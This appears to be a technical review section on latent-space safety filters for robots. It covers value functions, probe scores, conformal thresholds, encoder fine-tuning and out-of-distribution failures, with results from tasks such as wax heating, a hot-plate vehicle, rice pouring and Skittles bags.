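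### How a latent safety filter works

Most of the filters in these experiments follow Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The design starts from a failure classifier ℓ(z), whose output is negative for latent states in which the failure has already happened. That is too late for a filter, because once Skittles are on the table the robot can't put them back in the bag. The filter therefore also learns a value function V that satisfies

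V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. (If the model samples its predictions, V(z′) is averaged over the samples.) V(z) is the lowest classifier output that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a pan warms by 1 °C per step on a hotplate, and a lifted pan warms by another 2 °C before it cools. Let ℓ be 72 − T, the distance to the limit in degrees. A pan lifted at temperature T peaks at T + 2, and waiting raises the peak, so V = 70 − T. At 71 °C the classifier's output is still positive, but V is −1 and the pan will overheat whatever the arm does.

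At each step, the filter predicts the latent state that the ordinary policy's proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. In theory ε can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on their robot to allow for numerical errors and delays.

A latent state has hundreds of entries, so V can't be computed exactly. Reinforcement learning approximates V and the fallback policy from rollouts, without further trials on the robot. Each rollout starts from a recorded observation and stays short, at most 25 steps in one of the simulations, because longer rollouts drift from the training data.

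In a simulated task with toppling blocks, the classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the blocks lay flat. The value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. When a real robot arm lifted an open bag of Skittles under a deliberately poor policy, the filter reduced spills from 11 in 15 attempts to 4 in 15.

The failure classifier is often quite different from a frozen probe. Nakamura and colleagues trained it together with the world model in their simulations, as in the wax task, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the encoder learned from the safety labels. For the Skittles task, they trained the classifier afterwards on DINOv2's frozen vectors. This is closer to a linear probe, although the classifier had a hidden layer of 788 units.

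The filter can fail even with a perfect classifier, because any of the predicted transitions, the learned value function or the threshold can be wrong.

### The vehicle that stays on the hot plate

In the hot-plate simulation of Kim and colleagues, a low probe score coincided with a failing controller. The vehicle heats up inside a disc with a radius of 0.5 m and cools outside it. An infrared image shows its heat directly. A colour image shows nothing about heat while the vehicle is on the disc. An overheated vehicle looks burnt once it drives off, and still looks burnt after it has cooled. The probe's information score was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared.

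Kim and colleagues built one filter on a colour-only model and another on a model with both cameras, then started the vehicle at rest on the disc with little heat. The filter with both cameras accelerated the vehicle off the disc before it overheated. The colour-only filter kept the vehicle on the disc until it overheated, although there was time to leave. If the published heating rate of 0.03 is the heat gained per step, a cold vehicle takes 27 steps to overheat and only about 16 to drive off from the centre.

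According to Kim and colleagues, the colour-only policy learned to avoid seeing the failure instead of avoiding the failure. This can follow from the value function. Suppose ℓ is +0.75 for a vehicle on the disc, +0.75 for a clean one off it and −0.75 for a burnt one. Staying on the disc then has a value of 0.75, and leaving has a value of 0.75(1 − 2p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the vehicle will look burnt when it leaves. Leaving therefore has a lower value than staying for any p above zero.

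The same behaviour could arise if the classifier treats every frame on the disc as unsafe. V can never exceed ℓ(z), so it is already negative there, and leaving the disc gains nothing. The published errors fit this explanation slightly better, because 8.9% of the colour-only model's 16-step rollouts were false alarms and only 1.2% were missed failures. But the figures don't show how many of these errors occurred on the disc.

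The colour-only rollouts caught 96% of failures, so a test on recorded data would have looked reassuring, but the probe on single images gave the better warning in this case. The recordings came from random driving, in which the vehicle often leaves the disc and reveals its heat. The filter's own policy keeps the vehicle where the images reveal least, and that situation counts for little in an average over random driving.

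### The wax model trained to reconstruct infrared

On the real wax, Kim and colleagues also tested a model that receives only colour images but is trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. A robot using it needs no infrared camera. In each trial, the ordinary policy held the pan still on the hotplate, so only the filter could lift it. The temperatures below are converted from infrared pixel intensities and are given with the published spread.

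| World model | Information score | Trials with a lift | Temperature at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.221 | 3 of 20 | 68.7 ± 6.1 °C |
| Colour input, infrared reconstruction | 0.15 | 20 of 20 | 67.4 ± 4.2 °C |
| Colour and infrared input | 0.853 | 20 of 20 | 70.9 ± 1.5 °C |

Judging by the probe score, the model with infrared reconstruction should have done no better than the plain colour model, but the filter built on the infrared model lifted the pan every time.

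The gap between 3 and 20 lifts is much too large to be chance variation between trials. However, the experiment compares only one trained filter per model. Reinforcement learning was somewhat unstable, so Kim and colleagues used each filter's best-performing checkpoint, and another filter trained on the plain model might have learned to lift.

The score also depends only on whether the filter lifts the pan, so a filter that lifted it immediately at any temperature would score 20 of 20. A trial ended as soon as the filter's own classifier signalled a failure, so a trial without a lift didn't necessarily end with overheated wax.

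One possible reason for the success of infrared reconstruction is that the filter reads a latent state with memory, while the probe reads single images. Time on the hotplate is a good guide to temperature, and a model that has to reconstruct infrared images benefits from tracking that time. But the plain colour model has the same kind of memory, so this explanation works only if the new training changed what the memory stores. The value function also had little history to learn from, because its rollouts started from five recorded frames (about 1.7 seconds) and ran for at most 16 steps (about 5.3 seconds). Fitting the same linear probe to the latent states of both models would test the explanation directly.

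The model may instead have learned to predict the effects of actions better. In one held-out recording of a safe lift, the plain colour model predicted overheating. If the model predicts failure for both lifting and staying, the fallback policy has no basis for choosing to lift. Infrared reconstruction raised the F1 score of 16-step rollouts from 0.899 to 0.943, but this is weak support because always answering "safe" would score about as well. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effects of better dynamics from those of a better representation.

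A third possibility is that the fallback policy needs only a comparison between actions. Write Q(z, a) for the value of taking action a in state z. An error c(z) that is the same for all actions doesn't change which action is best:

argmaxₐ [Q(z, a) + c(z)] = argmaxₐ Q(z, a)

The same error does change whether the value falls below ε. In the pan example, the value is 70 − T for lifting now and 69 − T for waiting one more step, so lifting is better by 1 at any temperature. A controller whose temperature estimate is off by 5 °C will still lift the pan, but at a temperature 5 °C too low or too high.

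This explanation fits the results best because it accounts for both the reliable lifts and the scattered temperatures. With infrared reconstruction, the filter intervened on average 4.6 °C below the limit, with a wide spread. With infrared input, it intervened about 1 °C below the limit and much more consistently. The low probe score therefore matches the poor timing, even though it wrongly suggested that the arm would not lift reliably.

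Lifting was always the safe action in this task, so the fallback policy could succeed without knowing the temperature. If the wax also had to stay above a minimum temperature, the right action would depend on its current temperature, and I would not expect the policy to do as well from images that don't reveal it.

### Conformal thresholds for the rice bottle

The rice controller has no learned fallback policy. It predicts the result of each planned motion and allows the motion only if the highest predicted probability of a spill is below a threshold ε. Otherwise the arm holds still. (Holding still works for a bottle but would burn the wax, so a good threshold is only useful with a suitable fallback.)

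Kim and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from recorded failures. They had forecasts for 50 motions that had each caused a spill, and they wanted the controller to accept at most 12% of such motions. If a new spill is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that any ordering of the 51 cases is equally likely, its forecast is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks from lowest to highest. It therefore falls below the sixth-smallest recorded forecast with probability 6/51, or 11.8%. Using the seventh-smallest as the threshold would raise this to 13.7%, which is above the target.

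The sixth-smallest forecast was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Each controller then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Controller | Threshold ε | Spills with a full bottle | Completed pours with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.02 | 7 (14%) | 9 (18%) |
| Colour and touch | 0.24 | 7 (14%) | 30 (60%) |

Both spill rates are compatible with the 12% target, but the colour-only controller hardly distinguishes full bottles from empty ones. It does little better than a controller that ignores its camera and allows 12% of motions at random, which would satisfy the same guarantee. Adding touch more than tripled the number of harmless pours at the same spill rate.

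This difference did not show up in the probe scores, which were 0.962 for colour and 0.968 for colour and touch, because their label marks only spills that have already happened.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new spills, as Mootz and colleagues point out for their own filters. A single set of 50 spills can give a threshold that is too strict or too loose. If the cases are independent, the true acceptance rate lies between about 5% and 22% in 95% of calibrations. Stricter targets require more recorded spills. A target of δ needs at least 1/δ − 1, which is 99 spills for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

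A filter can also meet its bound on average but do worse on one kind of hazard. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent met its overall bound but accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The calculation assumes that new spills resemble the recorded ones, which may not hold for a different grain, a heavier bottle or a policy that tilts faster. The guarantee would then no longer apply to the old threshold.

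### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

An engineer whose frozen encoder scores poorly may decide to fine-tune it while training the filter. Tabbara and colleagues compared filters with frozen and fine-tuned encoders on three simulated tasks: the humanoid that must not touch a bowl, a car that steers around two obstacles, and a car that crosses an arena with hazards. They used five representations from pretrained networks and one from a network trained along with the world model. They measured violations as the average number of time steps per episode that the robot spent in a failure state.

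Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but in the arena it also made most filters too cautious. With the VC-1 network, violations fell from 53 to 19 per episode, but the car reached the goal in 24% of episodes, down from 38%. Without a filter, the car reached the goal every time, with 61 violations per episode.

Fine-tuning the encoder also makes the world model's dynamics unusable, because the dynamics model learned to predict the old encoder's vectors. Unless someone retrains the dynamics model, the filter can't predict the next state and has to judge a proposed action with Q alone. A probe score for the old encoder also doesn't apply to the fine-tuned one.

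In the task with a car and two obstacles, the classifier's accuracy did not predict how well the filter worked. With VC-1, R3M and ResNet as frozen encoders, the classifier's output correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 with the true distance to the nearest obstacle. Yet the filters on these encoders had 8.4 to 8.9 violations per episode, no better than the 8.2 without a filter. The encoder trained along with the world model had a lower correlation, 0.935, but its filter had only 4.7 violations. The filters in this task learned from the true distance instead of the classifier's output, so classifier errors can't explain the poor results. The cause must be how well reinforcement learning could fit the value function to each encoder's vectors.

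A probe on a frozen encoder would give the same score for a good filter and a bad one built on that encoder. On the humanoid task, the filter on R3M had 1.9 violations per episode when it used Q directly and 8.1 when it first predicted the next state. With DINOv2's patch vectors, the filter had 3.5 violations when it used Q directly and 1.9 when it predicted first. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this reversal to the quality of the predictions, which were visibly worse for R3M.

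Research on planners supports the same distinction, although it doesn't involve safety filters. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* also measured how well distances between latents rank candidate plans in the block-pushing comparison, where probe scores barely differed but success ranged from 49% to 93%. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the weakest model, 0.42 for a model that succeeded 64% of the time, and 0.41 for the one that succeeded 93% of the time. Even this measure, which is much closer to the planner's task, explains only part of the difference in success.

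*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room navigation task, reports that a linear probe explained 99.8% of the variance in the agent's position and concludes that the representation was not the bottleneck. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found that prediction error on expert recordings didn't rank models by their success. A planner uses the model to predict the states its candidate actions would reach, and expert recordings may contain few of those states. The paper uses its probe to diagnose mechanisms, not to forecast how well a particular training run will control the robot.

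### Rollouts outside the training data

A safety filter has the same problem as a planner, and the problem is worse for dangerous actions because recordings usually contain few of them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data didn't show the car entering one of them. Given actions that steer into this region, the world model predicted that the car would jump from there to a safe place. A failure classifier that labels the final predicted state "safe" is correct about that state, but the world model was wrong about the transition that led to it.

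The predicted latent may therefore look ordinary. In a related test whose training data contained no failures, Seo and colleagues trained value functions with several detectors of unfamiliar situations. The value function identified 56% of unsafe states when the detector used only the latent, and 87% when it used both the latent and the action.

Their own method trains several networks to predict the next latent and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. They tested it on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. Its conformal threshold limits how often familiar transitions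 cause an alarm, but not how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a road with a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as during training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Their alternative compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. As the difference grows, the filter searches a larger region around its next prediction and uses the lowest value of V it finds there.

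The method was tested on a robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, in 480 runs across four methods. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many of the throws that would otherwise have failed as the best rival method did. However, it can respond only after a prediction has turned out wrong. Its guarantee is also weak. With the settings used on the robot, in at least 75% of runs the prediction error stays within the search radius for at least 55% of the steps, less 17/T for a run of T steps. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes.

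Unfamiliar objects can cause a similar failure. Nakamura and colleagues found that their Skittles filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder gives similar vectors to bags that look alike, while the world model predicts the wrong motion for the stiffer ones. If so, a probe for spilled sweets might work just as well on the M&M's bags and give no warning that the filter would fail.

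Monitoring the prediction error would help when a bag moves unexpectedly, but it can't replace a probe. If the encoder doesn't represent a hazard, that hazard causes no difference between the predicted and observed latents.
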